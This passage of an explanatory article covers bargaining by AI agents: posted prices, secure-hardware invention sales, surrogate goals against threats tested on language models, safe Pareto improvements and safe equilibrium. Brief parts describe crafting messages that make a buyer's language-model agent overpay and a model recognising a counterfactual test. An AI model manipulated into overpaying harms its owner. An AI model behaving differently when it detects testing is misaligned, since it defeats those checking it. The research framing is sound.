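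The seller may want to recover that quarter by cutting the price after a refusal. A refusal at 0.6 suggests the buyer would pay less than 0.6, and the seller's best price for such a buyer is 0.4. After further refusals, the same reasoning gives 0.3 and then 0.25. If buyers accept the first price they can afford, these three cuts raise the seller's average gain from 0.16 to 0.21. Buyers who know the rule wait for the last cut instead. The table is based on the assumption that they lose nothing by waiting.

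| Prices the seller will offer | Price buyers pay | Seller's gain | Buyer's gain | Surplus lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 only | 0.6 | 0.160 | 0.080 | 0.080 |
| 0.6, then 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.120 | 0.180 | 0.020 |
| 0.6, 0.4, 0.3, then 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.038 | 0.281 | 0.001 |

A small loss from waiting changes little. If each round of delay destroys a tenth of the buyer's gain, a buyer who would pay up to 1 gains 0.4 by buying now at 0.6 and 0.54 by waiting one round to buy at 0.4. The economist Ronald Coase argued in 1972 that a monopolist selling a durable good may have to sell it at close to cost because buyers can wait for price cuts. Knowing the seller's cost also becomes useful again, because the buyer can work out where the cuts will end.

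So the design works only if the agent can't lower the price and buyers know it. It fails if the owner can approve a discount, or if a program sets the buyer's next price based on the last refusal.

### Bargaining inside sealed hardware

Two agents might avoid missed trades if they could compare their private data without their owners seeing it. A trusted execution environment, a sealed part of a processor, is designed to allow this. It runs a program on data that even the machine's owner can't read, and the chip can certify which program is running, which makes it harder to substitute a lookalike.

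*NDAI* (Stephenson, Miller and colleagues, 2025) models the sale of an invention by AI agents in such an environment. The buyer won't pay for an invention without seeing it, but after seeing it can use it without paying. Let $\omega$ be what the invention is worth with the buyer's investment, and $\alpha_0\omega$ what the seller could earn from it without the buyer. Without protection, the seller reveals nothing and earns $\alpha_0\omega$, and the buyer gets nothing.

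With the sealed hardware, the seller gives its agent the invention and the buyer gives its agent a budget. The agents examine the invention and bargain. If both accept a price, the hardware releases the invention to the buyer and the payment to the seller. Otherwise it deletes everything. The agents use the Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the two sides' gains from the deal. For a price $P$, that product is

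$$(P-\alpha_0\omega)(\omega-P),$$

and it is largest at $P=\theta\omega$, where $\theta=(1+\alpha_0)/2$. If an invention is worth 1 million dollars with the buyer's investment and 400,000 without it, the price is 700,000, and each side is 300,000 dollars better off than without a deal.

Stephenson and colleagues prove that this is the only equilibrium outcome if the agents serve their owners perfectly and the hardware is secure enough for the invention's value. The seller then reveals the whole invention to its agent. Both owners can know both programs and the bargaining formula, because the hardware only has to keep the invention secret.

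The result doesn't carry over to price limits, because the agents can inspect an invention but not a limit. Suppose two owners enter their limits into a sealed program that sets the price halfway between the two limits. Even if the hardware keeps the limits secret, each owner can get a better price by entering a false one. The owners are therefore playing Chatterjee and Samuelson's game and will miss some worthwhile deals.

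The outcome can also reveal a limit. A buyer who enters 100 dollars and pays 80 knows that the seller entered 60. If the program lets the buyer try again after a failure, the buyer can start at 50, raise the entry a dollar at a time until the seller's agent accepts, and pay about 60. The program therefore has to allow the two sides only one attempt.

How secure the hardware must be depends on what a thief could gain. In the model, the owners split the secret among machines from several providers, so that $k$ providers would have to collude to steal it. If others detect the theft with probability $p_k$, and each colluding provider then loses $C$, stealing doesn't pay as long as

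$$\omega\le\frac{k\,p_k}{1-p_k}\,C.$$

Stephenson and colleagues estimate that a provider caught in a breach would lose about 7.5 billion dollars in future business. With three colluding providers and a 4.4 per cent chance of detection, the hardware can protect a secret worth up to about 1 billion dollars. They call these assumptions "somewhat ad hoc", and the result is sensitive to them. The 4.4 per cent figure depends on a conspiracy being easier to detect than three separate breaches. If it isn't, the chance falls to 1.5 per cent and the limit to about 340 million dollars. One breach might also expose many negotiations, and 10,000 secrets worth 100,000 dollars each add up to 1 billion dollars.

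An outsider may also break the hardware's security. In 2018, researchers used an attack called Foreshadow to extract the keys that Intel's SGX chips use to certify their programs. Someone with such a key can forge a certificate for a program that copies everything it receives. Stephenson and colleagues recommend additional protection, including against people with physical access to the machines.

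Agents running in secure hardware can still negotiate badly. In the model, a budget cap limits the damage when the buyer's agent makes random errors. Suppose inventions are worth between 0 and 1, the seller's share is 60 per cent, and the seller's agent rejects any underpayment. Without a cap, the buyer's average gain falls to zero when errors can be as large as 0.4. A cap of 0.6 raises that threshold to 0.6. But a counterparty that knows which language model the buyer uses could search for messages that make the buyer's agent overpay every time, and then only the cap would limit the loss.

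### Threats against an agent known to give in

Posted prices and sealed hardware offer little protection against a counterparty that can do more harm than it would by walking away. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which Alice tells Bob's AI agent that she will spend $100 on negative advertising about Bob's business unless he leaves the local market.

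Suppose the advertising would cost Bob 1,000 dollars and Alice wants money instead. If she knows the agent always chooses the smaller loss and she can commit to carrying out the threat, she can demand 999 dollars.

Bob could publish a policy of never giving in. Counterparties who read and believe it have no reason to threaten him. But if Alice has already committed to carrying out a threat, or doesn't believe the policy, Bob loses 1,000 dollars and Alice spends 100 dollars for nothing.

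Bob can reduce this damage by giving his agent a surrogate goal, an extra goal that makes it care about something harmless to Bob. Tobias Baumann's *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats* (2017) describes such a goal as a "honeypot" for threats. For example, Bob could make his agent care as much about Alice burning 100 dollars of her own money as about her spending it on the advertising. Alice can then threaten to burn the money instead, and this threat is as likely to succeed as the original one.

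Suppose Alice demands 400 dollars and the agent concedes half the time. If she threatens the advertising, Bob loses 0.5 × 400 + 0.5 × 1,000 = 700 dollars on average. If she threatens to burn money, he loses only 0.5 × 400 = 200. Alice gains 0.5 × 400 − 0.5 × 100 = 150 dollars on average either way, so she has no reason to object. The surrogate goal protects Bob from harm when Alice carries out her threat, but he still loses whatever his agent concedes.

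Unlike a price limit, a surrogate goal has to be public, since Alice will threaten the advertising if she doesn't know about the surrogate. If she does know, she is indifferent between the two threats, so Oesterheld and colleagues suggest that Bob could also make his agent slightly less willing to give in to the harmful one.

### Surrogate goals in language models

Oesterheld and colleagues tested this surrogate goal in language models with 101 scenarios. In one, a fraudulent company threatens to spread damaging rumours unless a restaurant owner buys a listing in its directory. In the surrogate version, the company instead threatens to burn the money that spreading the rumours would cost. The researchers wanted each model to give in to the surrogate threat exactly as often as it had originally given in to the ordinary one.

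The researchers first had to stop the models from giving in to every threat, including pointless ones such as a threat to spend 100 dollars on baking pineapple pizzas. In early trials, even strong models often gave in to pointless threats as readily as to real ones.

Explaining the surrogate goal in a prompt worked poorly, but a method with three separate prompts worked much better. In the first, the model checks whether the scenario contains a surrogate threat. In the second, it rewrites that threat as the ordinary threat, and in the third, it makes a decision. The model doesn't see the surrogate threat when it decides, so it can't reason that burning money is harmless to its user.

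Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 (training it further on example answers) matched the target rates slightly better than the three-prompt method but had larger side effects. When money might burn but nobody was making a threat, the fine-tuned models' behaviour changed by about 9 percentage points, compared with 1 to 5 for the three-prompt method.

The models date from 2023 and 2024 and could only give in or refuse. No threatener took part, so the experiments don't show whether a real Alice would switch to burning money.

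She might not. Baumann's *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals* discusses two reasons. One is that people judge an agent's goals partly by its behaviour. An agent that spends nothing on preventing money from burning doesn't seem to care whether it burns, but spending resources to prove that it cares would be wasteful. Full disclosure could solve this problem if Alice can verify that the program she reads is the one she is dealing with.

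The other is that Bob may not know which threat Alice finds cheaper. He can make the surrogate threat cheaper for her to be sure that she prefers it, but this weakens his bargaining position. *Surrogate goals and private information* (2019) analyses the effect with the Nash bargaining solution. If the threat would cost the agent $T$ and the threatener $C$, and $\alpha$ measures how credible it is, the agent's payment is the $R$ that maximises

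$$(\alpha T-R)(\alpha C+R),\quad\text{which is}\quad R=\frac{\alpha(T-C)}{2}.$$

With $T=1{,}000$, $C=100$ and a fully credible threat ($\alpha=1$), the agent pays 450 dollars. If the surrogate threat costs Alice only 60 dollars, the agent pays 470. It pays the extra 20 dollars to make sure that Alice chooses the harmless surrogate threat.

### Safe Pareto improvements

Surrogate goals are a special case of safe Pareto improvements, an idea from Oesterheld and Conitzer's *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (2021). A safe Pareto improvement is a change in the agents' instructions that is certain to leave every owner at least as well off as before. The owners can be certain of this without predicting how their agents will play.

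In the paper's main example, two countries both want a desert with oil, and each leaves the decision to a commission. A country that sends its army to an undefended desert gets 5 and the other gets −5, so by default both arm. Each commission then decides whether to demand the desert:

| | Other country demands | Other country refrains |
|---|---|---|
| **Demand** | −3, −3 | 2, 0 |
| **Refrain** | 0, 2 | 1, 1 |

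If both countries demand the desert, they go to war. Now suppose the countries tell their commissions to raise no army, but to treat a clash of demands as if it were still worth −3 to each. Without armies, a clash is harmless and gives each country 1. The commissions face the same numbers as before, so they should make the same demands. In the game's symmetric equilibrium, each commission demands the desert a quarter of the time, and the new instructions raise each country's average payoff from 0.75 to 1.

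This argument assumes that the commissions never choose an option that is worse than another no matter what the other side does, and that they play two games with the same structure in the same way. The instructions must also be conditional, like the programs that read each other's code, because otherwise one country could keep its army and get 5.

An improvement may need options that the original game doesn't contain. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, add payments, including payments to outsiders. In their version of chicken, if one driver dares (goes straight) and the other swerves, the one who dares gets 5 and the other gets 1. Each gets 3 if both swerve and −9 if both dare.

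The agents write down "dare" or "swerve" instead of driving. If both write "dare", the owners choose one of the harmless outcomes, which is worth 6 in total, and pay 24 to an outsider. Each owner still ends up with −9, so the agents have no reason to choose differently than if they were driving. The owners sell the right to this payment in advance. In the mixed equilibrium each agent dares one time in six, so both dare one time in 36, and the right is worth 24/36, or about 0.67. Selling it raises the owners' combined average from 5.33 to 6, the most the game allows. But the plan assumes that money can fully make up for the other payoffs and that the outsider can't influence the agents. An outsider who could influence them could profit by bribing them to write "dare".

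Sauerberg and Oesterheld also looked for safe Pareto improvements in 50,000 random games of each size from three to nine actions per player. Allowing players to pay each other made improvements much more common than under earlier methods. It also tended to make agreeing on a particular improvement harder, because payments could move gains from one player to the other.

### Why an owner might refuse an improvement

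Owners may also make more extreme demands once they know that incompatible demands will do less harm. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024) has programs renegotiate when their original demands would lead to a bad outcome. Suppose a buyer with a limit of 100 dollars has a program that pays at most 70, and a seller with a limit of 60 has one that asks for at least 95. Renegotiation might set the price halfway between these demands, at 82.50, which is better for both than no deal. But a seller who expects this would rather demand 99, which raises the price to 84.50, and the buyer has the same reason to demand a lower price.

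The Center on Long-Term Risk compares this to moral hazard, where people with insurance take more risks. Once Alice threatens only to burn money, refusing does Bob no harm, so he would like his agent to refuse every time. If Alice expects that, she will threaten the advertising instead.

One remedy is for each side to accept an improvement only if the other's demands are the same as they would have been without it. To check this, a counterparty must know what the agent would have demanded without the improvement. If the agent is a short program, the counterparty may be able to work this out from the code. If it is a large language model, the counterparty would have to run the model with different inputs and hope that it doesn't recognise the test. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025) studies improvements based on commitments that others can verify afterwards, but observing an agent's actions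 doesn't show what it would have demanded without the improvement.

The two sides may also insist on different improvements and fail to agree on any. The Center on Long-Term Risk says it may help to adopt a surrogate goal before making any other bargaining commitments, because an agent that already has the goal would have something to lose from excessive demands.

### Safe equilibrium

Surrogate goals redirect threats, but an agent can also prepare for a counterparty that simply wants to hurt it. Sam Ganzfried's *Safe Equilibrium* does this by extending poker's restricted responses to other games. The agent assumes that, with probability $\varepsilon$, each opponent does whatever hurts the agent most, and otherwise plays a best response. The agent then plays its own best response to this mixture.

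Ganzfried's version of chicken gives 1 to a driver who goes straight while the other swerves, −1 to the one who swerves, 0 to each if both swerve, and −10 to each if they crash. In the mixed Nash equilibrium, each driver swerves 90 per cent of the time and averages −0.1. An opponent who knows that the agent follows this policy also averages −0.1, whether it swerves or goes straight. The opponent can therefore always go straight without lowering its own average, which reduces the agent's average to −1.9.

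If the agent puts the chance of a hostile opponent above 10 per cent, its safe equilibrium policy is always to swerve. This protects it from crashes, so it never gets less than −1. But a self-interested opponent who knows this policy exploits it by always going straight, so the agent gets −1 every time.

In another of Ganzfried's examples, being cautious means giving up less payoff. A defender guards one of three targets, and an attacker chooses one to attack. The table shows the defender's policy at different values of $\varepsilon$, along with the lowest average payoff an attacker could force on the defender.

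| $\varepsilon$ | Chance of guarding each target | Lowest average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.314 | 31%, 47%, 22% | −3.06 |
| 0.314 to 0.569 | 44%, 37%, 19% | −1.77 |
| Above 0.569 | 61%, 1%, 37% | −0.96 |

The first policy is part of a Nash equilibrium in which the defender averages −0.96. But an attacker who knows the policy expects the same payoff from all three targets, so it can choose the one that is worst for the defender and lower the defender's average to −3.06. The last policy guarantees the defender an average of −0.96 against any attacker, so a defender who has to publish its policy would do better to publish that one.

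Safe equilibrium adds little in ordinary price bargaining. The worst a hostile counterparty can do is refuse every offer, which gives the agent zero no matter what it offers, so preparing for that possibility doesn't change the agent's best offer. Safe equilibrium also doesn't help against a self-interested counterparty that knows the agent's limit and makes the final offer.

The agent's owner also has to choose $\varepsilon$, and a wrong guess can leave the agent too exposed or too cautious. Computing a safe equilibrium is in general at least as hard as computing a Nash equilibrium. Ganzfried's exact method took less than a second on average for two players with 20 actions each, but almost eight minutes for three players with five actions each. With several opponents, the definition assumes that each one chooses its most harmful policy alone, so two that coordinate could hurt the agent more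 than it has prepared for.
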